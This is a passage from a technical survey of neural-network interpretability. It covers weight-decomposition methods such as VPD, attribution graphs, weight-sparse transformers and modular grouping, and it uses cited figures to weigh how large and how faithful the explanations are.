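where q is the share of one piece's uses on which the other is also needed. With 10,000 groups and α at 1, pieces merge if they coincide on more than 13% of their uses. With α at 60, they have to coincide on more than 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they didn't tune α carefully, because most pieces turned out to be interpretable without grouping.

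One group they did use has pieces in two layers, and all of these pieces matter mainly at left angle brackets. But the procedure only detects pieces that matter at the same position in the text, so it would miss mechanisms whose pieces act at different positions, which are common in attention.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published this decomposition in 2026 with researchers from the MATS training programme. It splits 24 matrices in a four-layer language model. These matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The method, VPD, changes SPD in two main ways.

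The first change is to test the unneeded pieces at the worst strengths a search can find, as well as at random ones. In the one-weight example, random strengths give the right total on average, while the worst ones give 0 or 2. Testing only random strengths can therefore make a decomposition look better than it is.

The second change brings back a simplicity penalty. One rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. The penalty on importance doesn't encourage splitting such a piece, because splitting it doesn't reduce the number of active pieces. VPD's added penalty does, because it rises slightly faster than in proportion to how often a piece is needed. A piece needed at 500 positions incurs a penalty of about 4,480, and splitting it into two pieces needed at 250 positions each lowers the total to about 3,990. If this penalty is too weak,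 training tends to produce fewer pieces that each do several unrelated things. VPD therefore produces more pieces in total to make each one simpler.

Training started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) matter at each position in a text. Those 205 pieces contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights they come from. This reduction applies only to individual inputs. Together, the pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full collection is not clearly smaller than the original matrices. At one minute per piece, a person would need about four working weeks to read descriptions of the full collection, and more than three hours to read those for a single predicted word.

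Bushnaq and colleagues measured faithfulness by running the model with different pieces switched on. The table gives the next-token prediction loss for each run and how far into training the original model reached the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
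| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed pieces active, the model performs as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. It performs better when the supposedly unneeded pieces are partly active, so those pieces must still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million features, but the comparison is loose because the models are so different.

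The decomposition matches the original network poorly under a search for strengths that make their predictions differ. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

### Six pieces or 150

The size of an explanation depends heavily on how faithful it must be. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction when all the others are turned off, and found six, in two pathways. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female to the next word. The other responds to the verb "lost" by making pronouns such as "her" more likely.

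A person can hold this explanation in mind, and the six pieces alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. But that is higher than the original probability, which suggests that the explanation is missing something. When a search could choose the strengths of all the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. Requiring the prediction to survive such a search gave a set of 150 pieces, with a worst-case probability of 0.443. Many of the extra pieces probably suppress other predictions, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150.

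### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model, one that works layer by layer and one whose features write to several layers. They replaced the model's four blocks of neurons with each decomposition and measured how much its predictions worsened. For a given number of active parts, predictions worsened less with VPD than with the transcoders. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix or per block. It also held when they counted active parameters, which matters because a rank-one piece has more parameters than a feature in a layer-by-layer transcoder.

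The comparison favours VPD in one respect, because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each layer. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer performed best at every level of sparsity, though it did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training.

The pieces scored about as well as features from standard transcoders on a test of interpretability, in which a language model had to pick out the one text that didn't belong among several that activate a piece. They scored this well only when importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

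The clearest difference between transcoders and VPD was in splitting. Larger transcoders used more features, but VPD used about the same number of pieces when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original. Even the smallest run had nearly twice as many pieces available as VPD ended up using, so the experiment shows that spare capacity did not increase splitting, but it did not test what happens when there are too few pieces.

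VPD also splits attention layers, where a single piece can span several heads. In the second layer, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent words across most of the six heads. Switching off one of these pieces greatly reduced that attention. An explanation in terms of heads would have needed several components for this behaviour.

### Objections and replies

APD was very sensitive to its settings. In one hand-built network, Braun and colleagues found that small changes to the settings led to very different results, and they describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked. They say larger toy networks caused fewer problems, perhaps because the features interfere less with each other. SPD removed the most troublesome setting, k. But VPD's training guide still lists six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, and the weight of the importance penalty is among the most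 sensitive, so it is hard to tell whether the count of 205 active pieces is a fact about the model or a result of that penalty's weight.

The other practical objection was to APD's computational demands. Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case total memory grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues answer that simpler components would take less memory, and that understanding a network through SAEs also requires training one for every layer without knowing the right dictionary size. Rank-one pieces largely solve the memory problem, but VPD adds a large network to predict which pieces matter. By its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. An explanation that relies on this network to select the active pieces leaves that selection unexplained.

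It is harder to tell whether the network actually uses these pieces. All three methods assume that mechanisms add up in the weights. Braun and colleagues found this roughly true in their toy networks, and it is consistent with current theories of how networks compute in superposition, but they consider it an open empirical question for real networks. The best argument for the pieces is that they must add up to the actual weights and still work when whatever isn't needed is changed, which rules out lookup tables. VPD's failure under longer searches weakens that argument.

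Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict. Unused mechanisms each add a little noise. This noise normally cancels out, but a search can switch off exactly those mechanisms that push the output one way. They suggest requiring robustness only to changes that someone might realistically make. That is reasonable for editing a model, but they don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole network.

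They also edited what one piece writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose emoticons because only a few pieces seemed to handle them.

Rank may be the wrong measure of complexity. It applies to one matrix at a time, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one. Low rank also doesn't guarantee that a piece has a single purpose, which is why VPD needed its extra penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is and use their penalties only as stand-ins.

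## Keeping the connections between components manageable

An explanation made of simple components can still be unreadable, because the reader also has to know which components affect which. Among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be connected, so 10 components have 45 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. In the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues, the 205 components that matter at an average position have 20,910 pairs.

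In practice, many of these pairs are connected. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features through networks that generate images. Even after merging copies of the same feature, its graphs have 900 to 1,000 components and 270,000 to 410,000 connections, which is more than half of all possible pairs. Most of the connections matter little, since pruning about nine tenths of them, along with more than half of the components, raised one measure of error by about four percentage points. This still left around 400 components and tens of thousands of connections. Each connection lengthens the description, and people in Oberauer's memory experiment were much worse at remembering which item went where than at remembering the items.

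### Circuits and their size

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, drawn as a graph of components (nodes) and connections (edges). The term originally referred to directions in activation space, connected by the network's weights. Researchers now use it for almost any subgraph that reproduces a behaviour, including one made of whole attention heads.

To find a circuit, researchers remove nodes or edges and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. They often remove a node by fixing its activation at its average value, which is called mean ablation. The size of the circuit is the number of nodes or edges left when performance falls to a level chosen in advance.

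Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, found two circuits that matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of its edges removed. This is impressive compression, but a reader cares about how many edges remain, and removing 99.96% of a million edges still leaves 400.

The number also depends on whether the nodes are whole attention heads or single neurons. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this kind of problem by comparing five versions of a network that predicts steps in computer-checked proofs. The network has about 416 million parameters, and the versions range from one with no weights forced to zero to one in which 90% of the weights are zero.

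### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, explains one output token at a time. The method replaces the model's blocks of neurons with transcoder features, which predict each block's output from its input. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of every block from that layer on. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder produced a path of seven links, all between Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version used Copenhagen features only in the first layer. In a comparison on an analogy between capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the ordinary one.

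Shortening the paths makes the components more complex. Each feature has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to, about nine on average in the 18-layer model. The cross-layer graph may also be less faithful to the original model. In the ordinary version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

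The transcoder isn't accurate enough to stand in for the model by itself. With 10 million features, it gave the same most likely token as the 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections called error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match exactly, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

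input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Each term is one edge of the attribution graph. About a hundred features are active at each token, so the graph for a ten-token prompt already has about 1,000 nodes.

To prune the graph, the algorithm calculates each node's influence on the output by adding up the strengths of all the paths from the node to the output. Suppose 60% of the output's input comes from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and half of Y's input comes from X. X's influence is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and Y's is 0.4. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it equally strongly.

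By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically keeps one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs readable.

The table shows the effect of different thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from other nodes in the graph, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The rest comes from error nodes and pruned nodes.

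| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Possible pairs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 27,730 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 9,316 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 1,485 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 351 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. The most heavily pruned graphs therefore give the most completeness per node, but they leave 30% to 42% of the input unexplained. Even 27 nodes are far more than the handful of items people can keep in mind.

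### From 1,182 features to five boxes

The last step is to merge nodes by hand into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one. They tried to automate this but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

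*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the final diagram, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model takes a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

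Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give the node counts for the same prompt in the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features automatically by how they respond to a few related prompts, and compared the result with a published diagram made by hand. Replacement, in the last column, is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that flows through the grouped features. It is stricter than completeness, which gives partial credit for incomplete paths.

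| Stage | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | about 2.5 million | – | – | – |
| Graph after pruning by influence | 1,182 | – | – | – |
| Automatic grouping | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Hand-made diagram | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The five boxes contain less than 2% of the features in the pruned graph, and 70% of the influence doesn't go through them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how complete their final diagrams are, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but boring. In an addition problem, for example, many features only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics.

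A small diagram can still be useful for predicting the effect of a change. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and boosting those for Austin, Dallas or Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 when the features to boost came from the hand-made diagram, at most six when they were the most influential features regardless of meaning, and none when they were random. The test is generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any combination of groups worked. Across all pairs of states, the automatic groups succeeded 73% of the time, but only 19% on a similar task about the first names of painters.

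Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours to understand, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so reading the graphs for a 400-token answer at an hour and a half each would take 15 working weeks.

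### Connections the graphs leave out

Some failures come from the connections themselves. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the next token connects the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it leaves out the explanation, which is that the model attended to the first "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Explaining attention in terms of features would mean considering pairs of features, so the number of possible causes would grow with the square of the number of features.

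The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default but suppressed by a familiar name. Explaining why the model made up an answer can therefore require finding a feature that was off, among tens of millions of other inactive features.

Studying the fixed weights between features avoids drawing a new graph for each prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret. Features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, which they call interference. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together removes many meaningless connections. It also hides some inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time. The weights were much easier to interpret when they included only features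 active in two-digit addition, though the smaller model alone had 2,931 of these.

### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and limited the connections between neurons by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

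The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed all other nodes at their average activation and counted the edges between the remaining nodes. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

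The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 edges in the whole model, so someone could plausibly trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

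A circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its components have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the diagram have 1,217 more. The explanation is still useful because it correctly predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make a flat list look nested, and a very long list can dilute the average until a nested list looks flat. Dense models of similar ability also made the second mistake.

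This is better evidence than a low edge count, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy for interpretability. But they interpreted just three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also merged by hand some nodes that seemed redundant, and warn that merging can hide unrelated functions sharing the same nodes.

For a model of fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The larger model has more neurons with fewer connections each, so in this case having more components makes the explanation easier to read. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.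 They don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

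Later work has both supported and challenged these results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to avoid training a new model by splitting the weights of an existing dense one into sparse factors. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicates the main findings and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. This objection is serious because the search looks for any small set of nodes that performs the task correctly once everything else is frozen, and such a set might do so in a way the full model doesn't. Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test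 of faithfulness.

### Grouping units into modules

Grouping components reduces the number of connections a reader sees without changing the network. If 60 components are all connected to each other, there are 1,770 connections. Putting the components into six groups of ten leaves 270 connections inside the groups and 1,500 between them. A diagram of the groups needs only 15 lines, each standing for 100 connections. This is a real simplification only if the 100 connections behind each line do roughly the same thing.

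An early method from *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) makes that more likely by grouping units in the same layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after it. Standard clustering methods don't work here because they look for groups with many internal connections, and units in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Watanabe and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, ignored weights below a threshold, and used a statistical model to assign each unit to its most probable group.

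They then had to decide which groups to join with a line, and offered four rules:

- Draw a line if any unit in one group connects to any unit in the other.
- Draw a line only if the share of possible connections that exist is above a threshold.
- Of those lines, keep only the ones that are the densest for at least one of the two groups.
- Keep only the ones that are the densest for both.

If two groups of ten units have 4 of the 100 possible connections between them, the first rule draws a line between the groups and the second, with a threshold of 10%, doesn't. The same network can therefore look heavily or lightly connected depending on the rule. Units grouped by similar wiring also may not share a purpose that a person could name.

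Modules may not consist of whole neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for modules by testing whether removing one part of a network's activations harms performance on one task but not another, while removing a second part does the reverse. In networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The table shows how well different kinds of module separated these two tasks, with zero meaning no separation.

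| Kind of module | Network with softplus units | Network with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two rules for turning a neuron's input into its activation. In the tanh network, a more thorough search for the best sets of neurons reached only 0.08, but the network was clearly modular when the researchers looked at combinations of neurons.

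However, these modules take more information to specify. Sorting 100 neurons into sets takes one label per neuron, while a general rotation of 100 dimensions takes 4,950 numbers. Saha and colleagues also had to choose the two tasks in advance and put everything unrelated to them into an unnamed remainder. Their test shows that two computations can be separated, which is useful for changing one without the other, but it doesn't explain how either works.

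### Whether a module is simpler than its contents

When supernodes are built automatically, a group can easily grow larger than its name suggests. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and had it sort the features into named groups. They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Texts matched correctly |
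|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 83.2% |

With nearly eight times as many features to cover, the language model added about one group and put most of the extra features into existing ones. The diagram looks almost as simple, but each box holds over six times as many features. The names still scored well on the test in the last column, in which a language model saw a group's description and ten texts and had to find the five that activate one of the group's features. Guessing would score 50%. But the other five texts came from features that didn't fit any group, so a rough name may be enough to tell the two sets of texts apart.

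Rough names are enough for some questions. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times, and suppressing the group made the right answer less likely. On arithmetic, the names were too coarse to capture what researchers already know about the steps involved. Patel and colleagues also point out that their method ignores the connections between features, so a group's members may have different effects on the rest of the graph. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, address this by comparing features by both what drives them and what they affect, and by discouraging groups whose members push the output in opposite directions.

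Grouping features can make a component simpler for one prompt only. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to law and government in Texas, which doesn't matter for a question about Dallas but could matter for a legal question. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues used a supernode that combines features for Jordan, features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Someone who reused that supernode on another prompt would have to learn its contents again, and the experiments with rules about aliens suggest that unfamiliar names slow readers down even when the definition is one line long.

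A module is simpler than its contents if a reader can predict from its description alone what it does on new inputs and what happens when someone changes it. In the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the group of features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98. The last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the group for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The names of the groups don't explain the difference, so a reader has to go back to the individual features and their connections to explain it.
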